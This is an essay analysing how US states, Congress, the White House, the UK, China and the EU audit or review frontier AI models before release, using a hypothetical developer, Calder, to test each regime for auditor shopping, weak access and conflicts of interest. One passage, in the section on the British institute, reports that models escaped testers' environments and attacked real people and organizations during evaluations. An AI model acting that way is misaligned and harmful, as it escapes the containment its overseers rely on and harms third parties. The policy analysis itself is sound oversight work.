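Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state House passed it 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work.

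The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less demanding than that description suggests. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. That wording seems to let an auditor either check whether Calder-5 met Calder's safety condition or confirm only that Calder ran a trial, held a meeting and recorded a decision. Calder has reason to hire an auditor who prefers the narrower approach. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness.

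Neither approach covers whether Calder's threshold was sensible. The law lists topics that a framework must address but lets the developer decide how strict to be. A developer that promises little can pass an audit more easily, so tougher auditing could encourage vaguer promises.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is better than the minimum access that the developers' industry body recommends. But the law doesn't explicitly mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor may have to argue for both. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but leave fewer records to re-examine if the audit later looks doubtful.

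The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. That rule would have prohibited the European certifier's fee, which depended on approving a fake hip. It would have helped much less in Gujarat, where a factory could hire a different auditor next time. Calder can also replace its auditor every year, and the Illinois law doesn't require it to announce or explain the change. American companies listed on a stock exchange have to tell investors when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the old one. A similar rule would cost AI developers almost nothing and make auditor shopping easier to see.

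No state body licenses the Illinois auditors, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat their work. But the report must name everyone who took part in the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. A journalist or a future regulator could use the names to compare one person's reports on several developers.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The redacted copy also goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know little more about the audit than the public does.

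An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a release. The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the larger fine is small compared with Calder-5's sales. An unfavorable report could still hurt Calder, because Cooley warns developers that it might guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. That risk makes the auditor's findings matter more, but it also gives Calder another reason to look for an auditor who describes problems gently.

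The audit also comes late. Suppose Calder releases a new model every three months, replacing the old one each time, and its auditor reports every January. The report covers four models, and Calder has already withdrawn at least three of them. An annual audit can reveal bad habits and perhaps lead the company to correct them, but it can't replace a certifier who decides before each release whether the safety conditions have been met.

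### California's voluntary verifiers

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also announces the signing, although the Institute for Law & AI describes the bill as having failed.

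Lawmakers removed the bill's most important incentive before passing it. Under an early version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model, unless the developer's opponent proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. The change gives developers less reason to seek a certificate, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

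The final law creates a scheme that is voluntary for developers. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, covering issues such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor records.

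It is less clear how the agency would find out that an IVO deserved suspension. Each IVO must send an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report how many developers it assessed or how many it failed. The FDA, by contrast, publishes how often it overrules private reviewers of medical devices. California's agency could partly fill this gap when it writes the criteria, by asking every IVO for its pass rate and a list of developers that started an assessment and then left. An IVO that often picked up clients from stricter competitors would deserve a closer look, though a high pass rate wouldn't prove leniency.

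The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers would all save money if the tests were easy, so competition between the companies won't do much to prevent weak standards.

### California's register of auditors

The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that registration requires much less than a licence would. An auditor describes its services and methods and pays a fee. The state must then announce that registration isn't an endorsement.

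Registered auditors have to follow some useful rules. They can't evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed Calder's filters couldn't then audit them. They must keep the evidence behind each audit for at least ten years, so an investigator could go back to a suspicious one. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. This protection may matter most, because a false pass leaves little trace outside the audit firm, but the firm's junior staff know which tests they skipped.

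An earlier version of the bill banned an auditor from accepting employment with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bans individuals from seeking or negotiating a job there while they take part in the audit. Someone could finish auditing Calder on Friday and ask it for a job on Monday, and an auditor who plans to do that has a reason to go easy on the company during the audit. The law is stricter about movement in the other direction, requiring anyone who had an important role in what the auditor is examining to wait 12 months before taking part in the audit.

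Each audit report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is useful because a reader would know, for example, if the auditor had never tested Calder-5 without its filters. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, which already knows what evidence and access it withheld.

AB 1405 regulates auditors who check compliance with California law, but SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, doesn't require developers to be audited. For now, a frontier developer in California can avoid using either registered auditors or independent verification organizations (IVOs).

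### Connecticut's pilot and the bill in Congress

In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and that their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. With five IVOs, a developer that failed one's assessment could still switch to another. But five is few enough for officials to watch closely, and a small pilot is a good opportunity to repeat some of the assessments and find out how often the IVOs are wrong.

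The FRONTIER Act would set up a national system. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. According to BillTrack50, very large developers would need continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, which would judge whether a developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. Illinois auditors don't have to make that judgment. The IVOs would also report to federal officials, so a developer couldn't keep a bad finding to itself.

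The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An unfavorable assessment could therefore lead to a halt, but only if the danger counted as imminent and the secretary decided to act. A verifier that found Calder's filters weak might struggle to show that anyone was about to exploit them.

The requirement for a licensed verifier would reach fewer companies than the Illinois law does. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds for a very large developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, apparently over three years. If Calder-5 were Calder's only product, the company would earn

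$$\$30\text{ million} \times 156\text{ weeks} \approx \$4.7\text{ billion}$$

and would just escape. It would also escape the Illinois audit, because the bill would override state laws that impose duties on AI developers about auditing. Calder would then have no compulsory outside audit at all. The same could happen to a new company that spent heavily on a powerful model before it had many customers, even though the amount of harm a model can do has little to do with its sales. The government could raise these thresholds later.

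The bill was still before a House committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.

### Promises to use outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six signatories. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later legislation. The companies promise internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

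Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, exclude the largest risks from the review and still keep its promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. Under the accord, the findings also go to a committee of the developer's own board, whose members have a duty to the company.

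Both leading American developers support outside assessment in some form. OpenAI signed the accord, and Anthropic took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Anthropic has gone further in public by offering to place evaluators inside the company. But neither has given an outside assessor the power to stop a release.

In Europe, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code, published in July 2025, calls for independent external evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect society as a whole). A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is about as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. If the search fails, the developer must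 allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are understandable, but the developer initially decides whether they apply. Judging that a new model is about as safe as an earlier one resembles the judgement behind 510(k) clearance, so the choice of earlier model matters a lot. If no evaluator is available, a developer can still conclude that its model is safe enough, provided it allows for the uncertainty.

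In all of these arrangements, the developer would normally choose and pay the assessor. The arrangements differ more in who approves the assessor and what happens to its findings.

| Arrangement | Who approves the assessor | Who is sure to get the findings | What a bad finding can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Lead to a fine |
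| California | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | The developer | Count against the developer in court |
| Connecticut | The consumer protection department | The developer | Deny it a certificate that helps in court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The federal government, by licence | Federal officials | Prompt an emergency order to stop |
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer and its board | Persuade the developer to wait |
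| EU code of practice | Nobody | The developer and the EU's AI Office | Persuade the developer to wait |

Illinois has the strongest rules on publication. The federal bill requires the assessor to answer the most demanding question and provides the only direct route to a halt. A law that combined the two would be considerably better than either, but it would still lack the random assignment of auditors tested in Gujarat. Neither the Illinois law nor the California laws require back-checks.

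### Should verifiers compete for developers?

The American proposals for licensed verifiers draw on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance, which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors want a competitive market of independent verifiers.

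Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules can't keep up. A legislature that had written Hong and colleagues' novice trial into law might need another year to replace it after newer models made it outdated, while a private verifier could change its tests the following week. Competition could also improve the tests, because a verifier that found a reliable way to do eight weeks of testing in two would win a lot of business.

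A verifier could also win business by being lenient, which costs less than developing a better test. This is the Institute for Law & AI's main objection to letting developers hire their own verifiers. New York's licensed emissions garages seem to have competed by being lenient.

The natural reply is that the government would take away the licence of any verifier that let through dangerous models. Verifiers could then compete on price, speed and skill, but not on leniency. This works if the government can find out which verifiers are lenient. Suppose one of them judges ten models a year, two of which are unsafe, and passes 70% of unsafe models. It gives an average of 1.4 false passes a year. If only a disaster would reveal a false pass, and the chance of that is 2%, the average wait for the first discovery is

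$$\frac{1}{1.4 \times 0.02} \approx 36 \text{ years}$$

The back-checks assumed earlier for Linden raise the chance of discovery to 16% and shorten the wait to about four and a half years. A strict verifier that passed only 10% of unsafe models would wait about 31 years under the same back-checks. One discovery could therefore be bad luck, but two or three within a few years would be good grounds for taking away a verifier's licence.

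The reason for using private verifiers was that the government lacked the expertise to do the assessments itself, and back-checks would require it to have or hire some of that expertise. This weakens the case for regulatory markets but doesn't defeat it, because repeating one assessment in five takes far fewer specialists than doing all of them, and the government could do the repeats when no release was waiting for the result.

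Ball's comparison with bank supervision supports the idea less than it might seem to. American banks could choose between federal supervisors by changing their type of charter, and some supervisors depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Congress later abolished the office. Countrywide's loans would probably have gone bad under any supervisor, so the move may not have caused its collapse. But the case shows that a regulated company can shop for a supervisor even when every supervisor is a public agency.

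Lawmakers could keep verifiers competing without letting developers choose their own. Every few years, verifiers would compete for a small number of licences by showing the government how well they find faults, including faults planted in test models. The government would then assign a licensed verifier to each developer at random and set the fee. Verifiers would have a reason to impress the government rather than Calder, and to keep inventing better tests. They would have less reason to work quickly, since Calder couldn't switch to another verifier, so the contract would need a time limit. Verifiers might then rush as the limit approached, as drug reviewers may have done, so whoever runs the back-checks would have to look especially closely at verdicts given in the last few days.

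## Government review of AI models

A government could examine Calder-5 and decide whether Calder may release it, as the FDA does with pacemakers, instead of assigning the company a private verifier. Several governments now test frontier models, but most can't block their release. Of the four governments described below, only China requires official permission before a public AI service launches.

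| | Must the developer submit a model before release? | Can the reviewer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not under the June 2026 order, though another department has used export controls |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| China | Yes, if the service is open to the public | Yes |
| European Union | No, but the European Commission can demand access | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model on the market |

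### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary review with three steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". It uses classified benchmarks.
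2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses early.

The government doesn't pass or fail the model in any of these steps, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, while Calder's safety condition concerns biological weapons, so Calder-5 could go through the whole process without anyone examining that condition.

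The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. It lists the director of CAISI's parent agency, the standards institute NIST, only as one of the officials to consult. Yet CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The NSA decides which models matter most, but CAISI does at least some of the testing.

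An earlier draft of the executive order allowed the government 90 days. Trump postponed signing it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed version allows 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

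To see how much the cut might matter, suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and that testers are equally likely to find it on any day, taking 30 days on average. The chance that they still haven't found it after T days is

$$e^{-T/30}$$

| Length of review | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 14 days | 63% |

A team twice as large would cut the 37% to about 14% if its members didn't duplicate each other's work. More staff can therefore make up for some of the lost time, but not all of it. The novice trial in Massachusetts, for example, needed eight weeks in the laboratory no matter how many people supervised it.

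### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to a letter from five Democratic senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. At Calder-5's rate of sales, eighteen days offline would cost $77 million.

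The department relied on export-control law rather than the new order. The order does not change agencies' existing powers, so the government can stop a model without any procedure for evaluating models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter gave no specifics, and officials had described only one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read certain code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other companies' models could do the same without a workaround. It also said that American and British government testers had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that worked broadly.

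If that account is right, the shutdown was a false fail. But Anthropic had a lot to lose, and outsiders couldn't compare its account with the department's evidence. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process that Congress has written into law.

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. After CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July.

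Axios' source said the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Both statements may be accurate. No law made OpenAI wait, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to wait. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

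### Rules that few people have read

Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites Politico's report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. But Semafor reported that these companies had not seen the details when they arrived for a briefing on 4 August. Perhaps they had seen the draft but not the final text.

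If the companies did edit the draft, they helped write the rules for their own examination. Agencies often ask industry to comment on rules, so this isn't improper in itself, but agencies normally ask in public, where others can object.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework in a letter published by ARI (2026). They accepted that some parts may need to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and invites regulatory capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner noted that it was not even clear which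 models it covered.

The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what worries the NSA. It is much less clear why the government should hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or what a developer can do about a mistake.

### Attempts to make review compulsory

Senators from both parties discussed giving the government the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

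That same day, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection shows little about how much support it had.

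The government can require review of AI models without having the power to block their release. The law firm King & Spalding describes an earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, under which the NSA could offer guidance on a covered model, but the developer could ignore it and release the model anyway. The developer would at least no longer be able to refuse the government access to the model.

### The British institute

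The UK set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 inside the department for science and technology. Its staff test whether models can do things such as hack or help with biological weapons, and they try to get past the models' safeguards. They tell the developer what they find, sometimes early enough for it to fix problems before release. The institute isn't a regulator, and it has said from the beginning that its tests don't certify a model as safe.

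Developers give the UK AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, under agreements whose terms are mostly private. The institute publishes research, its testing software and some results. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, cautioning that the testers had limited time and resources. It tends to publish less detail about findings that could help an attacker, so the developer often learns much more than the public does.

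The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the institute would not be able to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, and the institute had no legal power to make either company submit one.

Models can also break out of official testers' environments, as they have broken out of developers'. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's own tests. A government that demands access to the most dangerous models has to be able to contain them.

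### Registration in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include ordinary chatbots. A company goes through four steps before opening such a service to the Chinese public.

1. It tests its own model, or hires an outside institution to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, blocked keywords and information about its training data.
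3. Provincial officials put their own questions to the model, and the national office reviews the application.
4. If the national office registers the service, the company may open it.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, ranging from inciting subversion and damaging the country's image to discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all of them and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Western safety frameworks could sensibly copy the last requirement, because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

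These tests mostly check what a model says. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for embarrassing or offensive answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for a weapon one time in ten would be a disaster. The rules also don't cover AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't apply to Calder's internal use of Calder-5.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Its lists leave out the services it rejected, so they don't show how strict it is. The system proves that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission without stopping the industry. But many of those services are variations on a few models, and the review counts unacceptable answers, which is much quicker than testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

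### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but developers that follow the code of practice normally send the office a safety report by the time they release a model with systemic risk.

If the office has doubts, it can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calder, whose revenue from Calder-5 is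 $1.56 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $47 million. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

On paper, these are the strongest powers any of the four governments has over the danger described in Calder's condition. After four months, the record was too short to tell how readily the Commission would use them, particularly against an American company.

Just before its powers took effect, the Commission spent weeks negotiating for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown software flaws (PPC Land, 2026). People familiar with the talks said Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, and that Washington generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to remain the leader in AI. The Commission and Anthropic reached an agreement by 1 June. The Commission's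 legal right of access should now help, but it applies to models on the European market, and a developer can keep its most dangerous model off that market while using it elsewhere.

### Whether government is a disinterested judge

The main argument for government review is that CAISI and the British institute don't compete with other certifiers for Calder's fee, and their staff don't earn more when Calder-5 passes. An agency such as the NSA also knows things no private auditor does, including how foreign spies break into networks and which capabilities would help them most. And a government can compel a company to obey if lawmakers give it that power.

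A government agency can depend on a developer without taking its money. Britain's AI Security Institute can examine a new model only if the company agrees, and a harsh public report might make the company less willing next time. The need for access can therefore influence a tester much as a fee would. Nobody has shown that this has softened the institute's findings, but the pressure would disappear if developers were required to grant access.

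An agency without its own experts has to rely on the developer's, so funding matters too. The think tank IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, which is less than three weeks of Calder-5's sales but would pay for about 44 trials like the one with novices. The British institute has had roughly £66 million a year. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, suspects that the American order gave the Treasury a leading role partly because it is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff survived recent cuts.

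Governments also want things from AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal court blocked the label, calling it retaliation against free speech. The June shutdown came from a different department and may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but when officials keep their reasons secret, no one else can rule out a connection.

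The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest. A model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous in the hands of criminals, but it is also very useful to the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks. If the NSA hopes to use a model, it has some reason to want the developer to finish it and keep cooperating. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but those limits are presumably in the unpublished framework.

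The US government's largest conflict of interest is probably the technological race. The order that sets up the review also describes "global AI dominance" as a national goal. Even the senators who criticised the administration's secrecy argued largely that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They may be right, but a reviewer who thinks this way will be reluctant to fail an American model. China's review has a different bias, because it partly checks whether a chatbot will criticise the government.

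A private certifier who wants repeat business will tend to pass models that should fail, whereas a government could err in either direction. It might pass a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival country, or block a safe one because the developer has offended a minister or because nobody wants the blame for a disaster. This makes a government's bias harder to predict and correct, but also means no developer can count on a favorable result.

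### Which safeguard answers which weakness

| Weakness | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can refuse access | A legal right to examine any frontier model, including internal ones | The agency may not know that a model exists |
| Politicians favour or punish a company | Statutory independence, with fixed terms and several years' funding | A later government can still cut the budget |
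| Outsiders can't check the reasoning | Criteria set in advance and published reasons, with a secret annex | The decisive evidence may be in the annex |
| The agency stops a safe model | A fast appeal to judges with security clearance | Judges may defer to the agency on technical questions |
| The agency runs out of time | No release until it decides | It has less reason to hurry |

Independence protects officials from pressure by ministers, but the officials may themselves want their country to win the AI race. Lawmakers could therefore separate the safety finding from the decision to allow a model. The agency would determine only whether Calder-5 meets its safety condition, and the law would forbid it to consider competition with China. A minister could still allow a model that failed, but would have to do so publicly and give reasons, which could include the argument that competition justifies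 the risk.

The senators asked in August for notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. Those protections would have been valuable to Anthropic in June. But developers will appeal only refusals, and the people endangered by a mistaken approval usually don't know about it. If only refusals can end in court, officials will learn that approving is safer for them.

A second government could help balance this. British testers don't work for an American president, and their country gains less if an American company wins the AI race, so their findings are a useful check on an American approval, and American findings are likewise useful for checking a British one. The joint reports of 2024 provided a little of this outside checking. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.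 If it does, it would remove one of the few outside checks on American reviewers.
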